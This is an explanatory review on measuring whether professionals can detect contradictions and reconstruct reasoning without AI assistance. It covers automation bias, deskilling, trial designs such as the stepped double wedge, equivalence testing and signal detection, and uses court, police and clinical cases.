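# Testing whether people can find contradictions and reconstruct reasoning under time limits without AI assistance

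## What does such a test measure, and why is good performance with the AI not enough?

Many professionals now use AI systems to summarise files, draft documents and recommend decisions, but a person must still answer for the result. A test of unaided reasoning checks whether that person can do so. The tester switches the AI off, hands over the case file and sets a time limit. The person must then find contradictions, give reasons for a decision, and reconstruct the argument that connects the evidence to that decision.

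A court order from Mississippi shows why such a test is needed. On 20 July 2025 a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order in a suit by a teachers' union. Senator Charles Grassley (2025) later wrote to the judge that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted a statute, made statements without support in the record, and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. The judge at first blamed "clerical errors" and declined to say more, according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. In October the judge, Wingate (2025), told the director of the courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and drafting tool, to synthesise the public docket, and that the order issued was an early draft that had not gone through the usual review.

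On that account, nobody checked the order, so the episode doesn't show what the judge or the clerk would have caught. But the judge also made a claim in the letter that someone could test. He wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, as opposed to an error in the core legal reasoning. That may well be right. To show it, a person has to leave out the four declarations that don't exist and see whether the order still follows from the ones that do. The test would be roughly to have the judge do this in an hour, with the docket but without Perplexity.

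Work like this can be called responsibility-critical, meaning that an identifiable person must answer for a decision and give reasons for it. Clinical care, flight operations and official decisions about people all fit. The term is descriptive, not a legal category. In medicine, the UK's General Medical Council (*Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*) and the Medical Council of New Zealand (*Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*) hold doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. HSJ (2026), a health-service news outlet, reported that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, though it closed six of the first eight at triage.

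### Three abilities, two conditions

*Contradiction detection* is noticing that two statements cannot both be true, or that a statement conflicts with the evidence. A *rationale* consists of the reasons a person gives for a decision. *Reasoning reconstruction* is rebuilding the steps from evidence to conclusion well enough to say what would change the conclusion, which requires more than giving a rationale.

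A single score for "understanding the case" would hide differences in what people can do. Suppose an AI drafts a recommendation of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a patient with pneumonia, but an old page of the file records a serious penicillin allergy. One doctor notices the conflict within seconds and removes the drug, but she can't explain why the patient needs an antibiotic because she relied on the draft and never looked at the X-ray. A second doctor misses the allergy but gives a decent rationale for the drug, which is that bacterial pneumonia is likely and amoxicillin is a common treatment for it. A third also misses the allergy on a quick read, but once someone points it out, she can reconstruct the whole decision: the X-ray and fever support pneumonia, the allergy rules out amoxicillin, and the drug would become an option again if a specialist showed that the allergy record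 was wrong.

Real files are messier, and some of their errors can't be found by checking the records. In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report for a Birmingham safety group that was about to review its advice to bar Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that the report cited a 2023 fixture against West Ham that never took place. It also said 5,000 officers were deployed for a match in Amsterdam, while the force's own records had about 2,000. Anyone with those records open could have caught the wrong number, but catching the false fixture takes outside knowledge or a list of results. The chief constable, who had to answer for the report, did not know where the fixture came from, and told the inspectors and then a parliamentary committee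 that the force had not used AI. Another interviewee traced the fixture to a search with Microsoft's Copilot, and the chief constable later conceded the point in a letter to MPs, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that in AI-assisted research, even experienced researchers can lose track of which statements came from evidence and which began as AI suggestions. Putting off the checking also makes earlier decisions harder to reconstruct. Sometimes reconstruction is impossible. Cooke could not establish what Dutch commanders had told the Birmingham force in a key video meeting, because nobody had recorded it, the accounts differed, and the officer who took notes by hand had thrown them away. A fair test has to supply the evidence people need to reconstruct an argument, because skill cannot make up for its absence.

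"No AI" means without the system under test or any equivalent. For other resources, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposed protocol for testing how well people judge claims, requires the tester to specify an access regime, which lists what a person may use, such as files, web search and colleagues. Working from sources and working from memory exercise different capabilities, even when neither involves AI. The list can be hard to write because ordinary tools may contain AI. The Mississippi judge mentions in a footnote that the citation-checking tool his chambers rely on has AI built into it.

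The test is timed because the work usually is, and a sensible limit is based on the job. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) contrasts a time-critical procedure, where a clinician has little chance to question a machine's explanation before acting, with an outpatient risk estimate that leaves room for review. Without a limit, a capable person could learn the case from scratch during the test, and the score would then measure how well they study more than whether they were ready to answer.

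### What a good score with the AI on leaves open

*Assisted performance* is how well a person does while the AI is available, and *unaided performance* is how well the same person does without it or any equivalent. For some purposes, assisted performance is the right measure. Patients, for example, care whether the cancer gets found. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish screening trial in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. But assisted performance is a poor guide to what the person contributed.

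Good performance with the AI is not enough because the same score can come from the AI's reasoning, the person's reasoning, or luck. If the AI makes twenty yes-or-no recommendations and gets eighteen right, Anna can accept them all and score eighteen, or 90%. Ben works through every case, catches both of the AI's errors, wrongly overrules two correct answers, and also scores eighteen. Carl overrules two recommendations at random. He has a 36 in 190 chance, or about one in five, of correcting one error and spoiling one correct answer, which would also give him eighteen.

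Testers should count the errors each person caught while using the AI, since this would distinguish Anna, who caught none, from Ben, who caught both. But Ben may have found those errors by asking the AI a second question or by comparing its explanation with its answer, so testers still wouldn't know whether he could find them alone.

Trials have the same difficulty. In one trial from Sánchez's review, fifty physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians used GPT-4, a model now long out of date. The median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to a first impression or rejected correct suggestions, but the trial did not measure which, and it can't be worked out from the 76% score.

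*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) distinguishes assistance that gives people material to reason with from assistance that does part of the reasoning and leaves them a finished output to review. A human makes the final decision in both cases. Greengrass makes the related point that two clinicians can reach the same decision after doing very different amounts of the thinking. A person's own confidence is not a reliable guide either. Greengrass cites a study of eye specialists' cases in which clinicians using a conversational AI grew more confident and felt less burdened even when they had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In about a third of cases, the rise in confidence was unjustified.

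### Four causes of failure

Someone may fail to find a contradiction or reconstruct an argument for at least four different reasons, which call for different remedies.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Sánchez reports experiments on both. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. In the other, ten readers examined cancers that an AI had failed to mark. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, against 71% when they worked alone. Both are small laboratory studies with far more machine errors than a clinic would see, so they don't show how large the effect is in practice. The effect may not be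 specific to machines, since physicians in a further experiment did about as badly when the same wrong advice was attributed to a human expert. An unaided test alone will miss automation bias, because a person who follows an AI's bad advice may do perfectly well without the AI.

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Sánchez looked for direct evidence of it among physicians using AI and found one study, of colonoscopy. A person may also *never acquire* a skill because the AI did the work through which they would have learned it. Greengrass argues that this can happen at any age, not just to trainees. A senior doctor facing an unfamiliar illness is a novice at treating it, and doctors are most likely to ask for help with unfamiliar cases. A single unaided test may not distinguish a lost skill from one never acquired. Greengrass predicts that re-teaching would, since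 people relearn a lost skill faster than they learn a new one. Memory research supports this, but for clinicians who use AI it is still a prediction. Greengrass also describes *mis-skilling*, in which a person absorbs the AI's mistakes and goes on reasoning from them.

*Loss of situation awareness* is a different problem. The person still has the skill but does not know the current state of the case, because they watched the work instead of doing it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find this among software developers who supervise AI agents and become too unfamiliar with the code to fix even simple faults. Such a person might pass a test on a new file if given time to read it, but fail a test on the file they signed last week.

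The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about chemical plants and cockpits. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and operators tend to take over when something unusual is wrong and they need more skill than average. They also need time to learn the plant's current state. In manual plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over at once has little information to act on. The first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on years of manual control, which their successors would lack. Operators also had to judge whether the machine was doing the job properly, even though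 the company had installed it because it did the job better than they did. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by some studies, but she ran no experiment of her own. Her argument also applies imperfectly to judges and caseworkers, who can often take time that a pilot or reactor operator cannot, because a case file mostly stays the same while they think. Mitchell and colleagues nonetheless apply the argument to AI agents almost unchanged, and they also claim that prolonged use of AI wears down the capacities needed to oversee it. An unaided test could check the part of that claim about fading skills.

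### Where the parts of the test come from

The full test combines ideas and methods from three areas of research. The sudden takeover, the time limit and the idea of situation awareness come from human factors, the study of people working with machines. Learning research found that doing well with support is different from having learned something, and it supplies the practice of testing people later, on new material, without the support. Experiments on people working with AI supply the comparison of assisted with unaided work and the method of planting known errors in the machine's advice. Trattner says that neither delayed testing nor taking the tool away is a new idea. His own protocol has people judge whether claims are true, which is closer to detecting contradictions than to reconstructing an argument. No published study seems to have tested all three abilities together, with a time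 limit and no AI, in people who have to answer for the decision, so the evidence has to come from studies that each tested part of this combination.

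## Which comparison shows what AI use has done to a person's own ability?

To find out what a year of working with an AI has done to a person's own ability, a tester has to compare how well she works without it now with an estimate of how well she would be doing if she had spent the year differently. Switching off the AI and measuring how far her score falls is not enough, because the score could fall even if she had lost no skill. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that worse performance after a useful resource disappears is not in itself evidence that using it did any damage. For example, an accountant who loses her spreadsheet will add up columns more slowly, but she may still add as well as she did before she had one.

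### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the comparisons precisely. They mainly have doctors in mind, who see an algorithm's recommendation for one patient after another and make the final decision themselves. A doctor's performance on today's patient can depend on whether she has the AI now and on whether she had it for earlier patients, which gives four situations. Suppose the shares of correct decisions are as follows (the numbers are invented):

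| | AI off now | AI on now |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the AI before | 70% | 80% |
| Used the AI on every earlier case | 62% | 85% |

Write Y(past, now) for the average score, with 1 for "AI" and 0 for "no AI". Y(1, 0), for example, is the score of people who have always had the AI and have just lost it, which is 62%. Wang and Baiocchi's four effects are then differences between these scores:

| Effect | What it compares | Formula | Example |
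|---|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | AI on every case with AI on none | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 85 − 70 = +15 |
| Immediate, δ | First use of the AI with no use | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation, Δ | Long use of the AI with first use | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 85 − 80 = +5 |
| Skilling, λ | AI removed after long use with no use | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 62 − 70 = −8 |

The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect (τ = δ + Δ, or 15 = 10 + 5), because the first-time score of 80% cancels out. The skilling effect isn't part of that sum, so a trial could measure exactly how much the AI helps, and how that help changes with use, but give no information about what people can do without it.

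The tool-removal cost is the drop a tester sees when switching the AI off. After long use, it is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = 85 − 62 = 23 points, which equals the global effect minus the skilling effect, τ − λ = 15 − (−8). These people would have lost 15 of the 23 points even if they were as good without the AI as people who never used it. Only the other 8 points are a shortfall in their own ability.

A tester who knows only the 85% and the 62% cannot make that split. The drop is 23 points whatever people who never used the AI would score. If they would also score 62%, the skilling effect is zero, but if they would score 55%, using the AI has improved people's unaided work by 7 points. The absence of a drop can mislead too. If long-term users scored 62% both with and without the AI, removing it would not lower their score, yet they would still be 8 points behind their colleagues who never used it.

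The +5 for habituation may come from people learning when the AI tends to be wrong. But if the AI is right 85% of the time, a person can also get from 80% to 85% by accepting everything it recommends, as Anna did with her twenty recommendations. Wang and Baiocchi model this case, and in their model growing automation bias raises accuracy whenever the algorithm does better than chance. A positive habituation effect and a negative skilling effect can easily occur together.

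The signs of the immediate effect and habituation still help in deciding what to fix. If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, people do worse at first and then learn to use the tool, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest training them before they use it on real cases. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, the benefit is wearing off. People may be relying on the AI too much or may have started to ignore it. The numbers don't distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers also recommend interviews.

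Each of the four effects is defined at a particular time. If the global effect grows over a year, part of the growth is habituation and the rest is a change in the immediate effect, which can happen because the cases have changed or people have become more experienced at the job. In symbols, τ(t) − τ(0) = [δ(t) − δ(0)] + Δ(t), where time 0 is the start.

The split between immediate and habituation effects comes from Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*. One of their examples was a programme that mailed households a monthly report on their energy use. The first report cut consumption, but the effect shrank dramatically after a few more. Wang and Baiocchi added the skilling effect, which matters much more for AI than for junk mail. (Readers who go back to the earlier paper should note that λ there stands for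 habituation.)

### Lost skill or slower learning?

A negative skilling effect can mean that people lost a skill or that they never developed it, so Wang and Baiocchi go further than the comparison supports when they say it suggests "deskilling". Suppose everyone in the example scored 60% at the start. With practice, the people without the AI rose to 70%, while the people with it rose to 62%. The skilling effect is −8, even though nobody's ability declined. If everyone had started at 70%, the same −8 would be a loss. Telling these cases apart also requires an unaided test at the start, with material of the same difficulty.

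A starting test alone is not enough either. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants' unaided performance improved substantially between a test before the AI was available and a test afterwards, so a before-and-after comparison would show no harm. But participants who had asked the AI for help in between got 3.42 items right per minute in the final test, against 3.86 for those who had not. This comparison is also flawed, because people chose whether to ask and the weaker solvers may have asked more. The researchers avoided this problem by also randomising the cost of help.

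The difference may not matter much to the person who has to answer for a decision. She has to find the contradiction either way, and whether 62% is good enough depends on the job. The difference matters more to an employer choosing a remedy.

### The comparison group changes the verdict

Trattner, whose protocol tests how well people judge claims, defines two measures that overlap with these. His *epistemic transfer effect* is the difference in later unaided performance on new cases between two kinds of earlier practice:

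ETE = average later score after practice c − average later score after comparison activity k

The people, the type of case, the delay and the access regime have to be the same on both sides. His *tool-removal cost* keeps the earlier practice the same and varies whether the tool is available now:

TRC = average score with the tool − average score without it, both after practice c

Trattner stresses that the second measure describes what the tool contributes now and isn't evidence that anyone has lost a skill, despite the word "cost".

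The activity k can be verifying similar claims without AI, which he calls active practice, or an unrelated task of the same length. In his hypothetical example, people who practised with the AI and people who practised unaided both later score 70% without it, while people who did no extra practice score 60%. The tool-removal cost is 20 points. The AI group gained 10 points compared with no extra practice, but nothing compared with active practice.

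Trattner calls the second of these results "verification on loan": the tool helps while it is there, and later unaided performance is equivalent to that of the comparison group. The name is a little misleading, because in his example the AI users did learn something. They learned as much as they would have by doing the work themselves. His matrix covers the other combinations:

| Effect of having the tool now | Later unaided score is lower than the comparison group's | Later unaided score is equivalent | Later unaided score is higher |
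|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Help now, penalty later | Verification on loan | Help now, gain later |
| Makes no material difference | Penalty later | Equivalent on both measures | Gain later |
| Harms | Harm now, penalty later | Harm now, equivalent later | Harm now, gain later |

A result belongs in one of these cells only if the data are precise enough to support both parts of that cell's label. Otherwise, Trattner classes it as unresolved.

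The skilling effect is close to an epistemic transfer effect measured against active practice, since Wang and Baiocchi's never-assisted group makes decisions unaided throughout. The two effects differ mainly in when they are measured. Wang and Baiocchi measure the skilling effect on the first decision after the AI is removed, when some of the shortfall might just come from the disruption of working in a new way. Trattner measures after a delay, for example one to two weeks.

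The right comparison group depends on the choice someone faces. A hospital deciding whether to give its radiologists an AI should compare radiologists who use it with radiologists who still read scans without it, because that is what its staff would otherwise do. If trainees would otherwise never see a certain kind of case, the fair comparison is with trainees who get no extra practice. An organisation that has already decided to use AI may only want to know which of two interfaces leaves people more capable, in which case both groups should have AI.

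The choice of comparison also affects whether an effect seems to last. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on 375 people who each held a strong misconception about psychology. One group discussed it with an AI that tried to correct it, another read an accurate textbook-style passage, and a third talked to an AI about something neutral. The experiment measured belief in the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than skill, but the choice of comparison raises the same problem.

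Immediately afterwards, belief was 36.6 points lower in the corrected group than in the neutral group. Two months later the gap was 20.8 points. It had shrunk by 15.8 points, but belief in the corrected group had risen by only 6.0. The other 9.8 points, about 62%, came from the neutral group, whose belief fell although nobody had corrected it. The researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception, and extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the average. The 62% estimate depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out. The gap between the corrected and textbook groups barely moved, from 9.8 points to 8.2, because belief had risen again in both.

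So the same correction faded a lot or hardly at all, depending on the comparison. A study of AI and skill could go wrong in the same way. If the unaided group loses skill because it has fewer cases to work on, a negative skilling effect will shrink even though the AI users have recovered no skill.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Verification on loan requires two groups to be equivalent, but researchers often report that groups don't differ because a comparison gave a p-value above 0.05, without testing for equivalence. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* why this is a mistake. A nonsignificant result can mean that there is no difference large enough to matter, or that there is one and the study was too small or too noisy to detect it.

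A study can rule out differences large enough to matter, but it can't show that a difference is exactly zero. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say 5 points or more in either direction. The researcher then usually runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference is +5 or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −5 or less. If the researcher can reject both hypotheses, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval (the range of differences compatible with the data) lies between −5 and +5.

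Because the tests for difference and equivalence are separate, a study can have four outcomes (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). It may find that the groups differ, that they are equivalent, or both (a real difference too small to matter), or it may be inconclusive.

In Trattner's study, 552 American adults practised checking health claims with one of two AI interfaces or by working from sources. One interface gave the AI's answer first, and the other showed the evidence and asked for a judgment before revealing the answer. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without the AI. The odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high in the evidence-first group as in the answer-first group (95% interval 0.62 to 1.002, p = 0.052). This difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, but the study doesn't show that the interfaces did equally well either, because a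 test for equivalence within 5 points was also inconclusive.

In the same study, people using the answer-first interface were right on 88.6% of claims with the AI and 69.2% without it, a gap of 19.4 points. But everyone did the four assisted claims first and the four unassisted ones last, so fatigue or practice could account for part of the gap. Trattner therefore doesn't count it as a tool-removal cost, which requires randomly assigning when the tool is available.

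The equivalence bounds need as much thought as the test. In the misconception experiment, the gap between the AI and textbook groups changed by 1.6 points over two months, with a 90% interval from −4.1 to 7.2. This result counts as equivalent to no change if the bound is 7.5 points, but is inconclusive if it is 5. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, who chose their bounds after the data were available, point out that under a 7.5-point bound, a change three quarters as large as the AI group's initial advantage would count as negligible. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule, since the right bound depends on the consequences of acting on the result. Even a 5-point bound would treat missing a drug allergy in one more patient out of every twenty as negligible.

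Narrow bounds also require many people. Lakens calculates that a two-group study needs 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero and the bound is half a standard deviation. It needs 191 per group if the bound is 0.3 standard deviations, and 429 if it is 0.2. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a 5-point bound is a third of a standard deviation, and his formula gives about 155 people per group. Recruiting that many judges or air traffic controllers for a trial would be hard.

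### A trial that can measure all four effects

In many trials, each person gets the AI on some cases and not on others. This is efficient because each person serves as their own comparison, but it assumes that seeing the AI on one case doesn't affect how they decide the next. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They discuss a Wisconsin trial in which a single judge saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for the rest. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore a score she sees only half the time, and the trial would then understate the effect of always providing it. She might also carry over patterns from the scored cases to the unscored ones. Either way, the unscored cases don't show how a judge who had never seen the scores would decide.

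Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large the error can get. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time, long exposure makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and a coin toss decides whether it is used in each case. People in the trial then see the algorithm half as often as they would if it were always on. By their formula, a long trial would understate the global effect by 8 percentage points.

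An alternative is the *stepped double wedge* design, which randomises people rather than cases. With five periods there are ten groups. One always has the AI and one never does. Four start without it and gain it permanently in period 2, 3, 4 or 5, and four start with it and lose it permanently in one of those same periods. An ordinary stepped wedge trial, familiar in medicine, has only the groups that gain the treatment. The groups that lose it form the second wedge, which makes the skilling effect measurable.

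In period 3, for example, the skilling effect is the average score of people who have just lost the AI minus that of everyone who hasn't had it yet. People due to get the AI in periods 4 and 5 count as never assisted until then, so they can be used twice. The immediate effect is the difference between people who have just gained the AI and the same not-yet-assisted group. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had the AI since the start and those who have just gained it.

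The drawback is that each comparison uses only some of the people. Wang and Baiocchi derive the group sizes that minimize the worst-case total error across the four estimates. With five periods, their formulas put about 15% of people in the never-assisted group, 12% in the always-assisted group, and only 7% to 9% in each group that loses the AI, which is six to eight people in a trial of 89. The estimate of the global effect also uses fewer people over time, falling from about 83% in period 2 to 27% in period 5. A trial with only always-assisted and never-assisted groups would use everyone throughout.

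Wang and Baiocchi also ran simulations to see when the double wedge estimates the global effect better than randomising case by case, counting both bias and random error. If exposure makes people up to 20 points more likely to agree with the algorithm, the double wedge needs about 175 people to do better. It needs about 833 if the increase is 10 points and about 3,678 if it is 5 points. When people instead tire of false alarms and start ignoring the algorithm, the double wedge does better only at the strongest drift simulated, and then only with more than about 5,800 people.

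Those thresholds aren't estimates of how many people are needed to measure skilling, because the simulations included no skilling effect. Case-by-case randomisation also can't measure skilling without extra assumptions about how exposure changes people, however precisely it estimates the global effect.

A tester who doesn't need to know how the effects develop over time can use a simpler design, which gives a random half of the staff the AI for six months and then tests everyone without it. The difference between the two groups' scores is the skilling effect. With 89 people, each group has about 45. If the tester instead lets a random half of each group use the AI during the test, the results give the table of four scores at the start of this section, with about 22 people in each cell.

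None of these designs works well when colleagues talk to each other. If doctors without the AI pick up habits from doctors with it, the comparison is contaminated, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites instead. They also assume a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation. Large language models write free text, respond to how people prompt them, and adapt to the user, so the method doesn't strictly cover them. The four effects still make sense for a chatbot, but "long use of the AI" will mean something different for each person.

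### What trials have measured so far

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, reported in 246 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) tested whether its effect changed with repeated use or carried over after it was removed. Fewer than 51 must have measured a skilling effect, because some of those trials tracked people only while the AI was on.

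The count is approximate because an AI tool called Elicit searched for and screened the studies, and one person checked the data it extracted. She changed Elicit's classification of repeated exposure for 36 trials, 22 of them from no to yes.

Of the trials, 189 randomised people, 52 randomised individual decisions and 11 randomised groups of people. Sixty-five of the 189 were crossover trials, in which each person works for a stretch with the AI and a stretch without it, in random order. This design can blur the measurement of unaided ability because, in the second stretch, half the people have just gained the AI and the other half have just lost it. With the scores from the invented example, that comparison is 80% against 62%. The 18-point difference is the immediate effect minus the skilling effect, and the two can't be separated without a group that never had the AI.

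Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each. Making 28 decisions may be enough to change how much someone trusts an algorithm, but it gives a professional skill very little time to fade.

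## How is the ability to detect contradictions measured?

To score how well each person detects contradictions, testers usually plant known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in the test material and count how many the person finds. The count also depends on the kind of mistake, whether people know there is something to find, how many of the cases are faulty, and how readily people object when nothing is wrong.

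### What to plant

Suppose an AI drafts a letter to a family doctor about a patient who is leaving hospital. A tester could plant four kinds of mistake in it:

| Mistake | Example | What a person needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Clash inside the text | The letter calls the patient's kidneys healthy, then lowers a dose because of kidney failure | The letter alone |
| Clash with the source file | The letter reports no allergies, but the file records one to penicillin | The letter and the file |
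| Clash with professional knowledge | The letter tells a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, to take ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding | The letter and medical training |
| Omission | The letter leaves out a spot on a lung scan that needs a follow-up | The file, and knowledge of what such a letter should contain |

People can be good at one of these and poor at another, so testers should report the scores separately. A new clerk with the file open could catch the missing allergy but probably not the ibuprofen, while an experienced doctor without the file could do the reverse.

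Strictly speaking, an omission is a contradiction only if the letter claims or implies that it is complete. Omissions still belong in the test because the doctor who signs the letter is also responsible for what it leaves out. They may be unusually hard to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

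The small experiment described earlier found that people who read mammograms have a similar problem with cancers that an AI fails to mark. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment. The ten readers worked for the NHS breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, so inexperience doesn't explain why they missed so many cancers. Eye-tracking may help explain it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers fixated less often and looked for less time when the AI had missed a cancer.

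### Searching and noticing

A tester can tell a doctor that a letter contains a mistake and ask her to find it (prompted search), or give her a stack of letters to sign or amend as usual and see whether she objects to the faulty ones (unprompted noticing). Prompted search measures whether she can find a mistake once she is looking, while unprompted noticing also depends on whether she looks. If she does well when prompted and badly when not, more medical training is unlikely to help, but more time per letter or a different checking routine might.

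Readers often miss contradictions even when no AI is involved. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave children short essays that contradicted themselves, and many twelve-year-olds found nothing wrong. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The Illusion of Knowing*, told students to look for contradictions, but many still missed them while rating their own understanding as high. Because some missed contradictions are ordinary failures of reading, a tester needs a comparison group before blaming AI for them.

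People who use AI agents describe the same lapses. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and after the AI had done well several times in a row. Some did this on purpose, while others realised only when something went visibly wrong. One said that finding an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Several also described staying busy without thinking about the content, for example by repeatedly telling the agent to fix something that hadn't worked. Twelve people's recollections can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest that a tester shouldn't treat activity as evidence of checking.

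The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check that everyone could see in another two. In the last two, the code passed the check but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result.

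After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but one participant said the results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Once people discover a planted error, they may start looking for others, so the first faulty case is the best measure of what they would notice unprompted at work.

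People may not stay suspicious for long after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat the difference as suggestive.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded the step at which checking failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the required check. In 40, they examined a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more without a targeted check. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

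A tester who records these steps can see where someone went wrong, as well as whether they objected. Someone who never thinks of testing a refund has a different problem from someone who sees the wrong balance and doesn't realise what it means. Confidence ratings are a poor substitute for these records. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. All of these results are for assisted performance, since people could ask the agent to check its own code, and some did.

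### Separating skill from willingness to object

The number of mistakes a doctor catches doesn't show how well she can tell faulty letters from sound ones, because she could catch every mistake by objecting to every letter. Among Litvak's AI reviewers, one system made 704 comments and caught 66 of the 100 planted errors, while another made 227 comments and caught 52. Litvak didn't measure how many comments were wrong, so the first system may be better at finding errors, or it may have caught more only because it commented more.

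Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study this kind of judgment, separates the two by measuring a *hit rate*, the share of faulty cases to which a person objects, and a *false alarm rate*, the share of sound cases to which she objects. An objection should count as a hit only if it identifies the planted mistake, because a doctor who rejects the letter over its spelling hasn't found the missing allergy.

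The theory assumes that every case gives the person some impression that something is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for faulty cases, but it varies, and the two sets of impressions overlap. The person objects whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. If both sets follow bell curves with the same spread, the distance between their averages measures how well she can tell the cases apart. This distance is d′ ("d-prime"), in standard deviations:

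d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the person objects to sound and faulty cases equally often. The threshold has its own measure, the criterion c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A higher c means that the person is more reluctant to object. Now suppose that a group of caseworkers takes an unaided test before an office introduces an AI, and a test of equal difficulty a year later (the numbers are invented):

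| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| A year later | 60% | 4% | 0.25 | −1.75 | 2.00 | 0.75 |

The caseworkers' d′ has barely changed, even though their hits fell by 20 points. A tester who looked only at hits might conclude that they had lost a quarter of their skill. If d′ had stayed at exactly 2.12 while greater reluctance to object reduced false alarms to 4%, hits would have fallen to about 64.5%. So roughly 15.5 of the 20 points come from that reluctance, and only 4.5 from a reduced ability to tell good files from bad.

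The people whose files contain the mistakes are no better off for this, since the caseworkers now miss 40% of the faults. But retraining the caseworkers to recognise errors would address the smaller part of the problem, so the office would do better to find out why they have stopped objecting. They may have learned that objections cause delay, or they may assume that someone has already checked the file.

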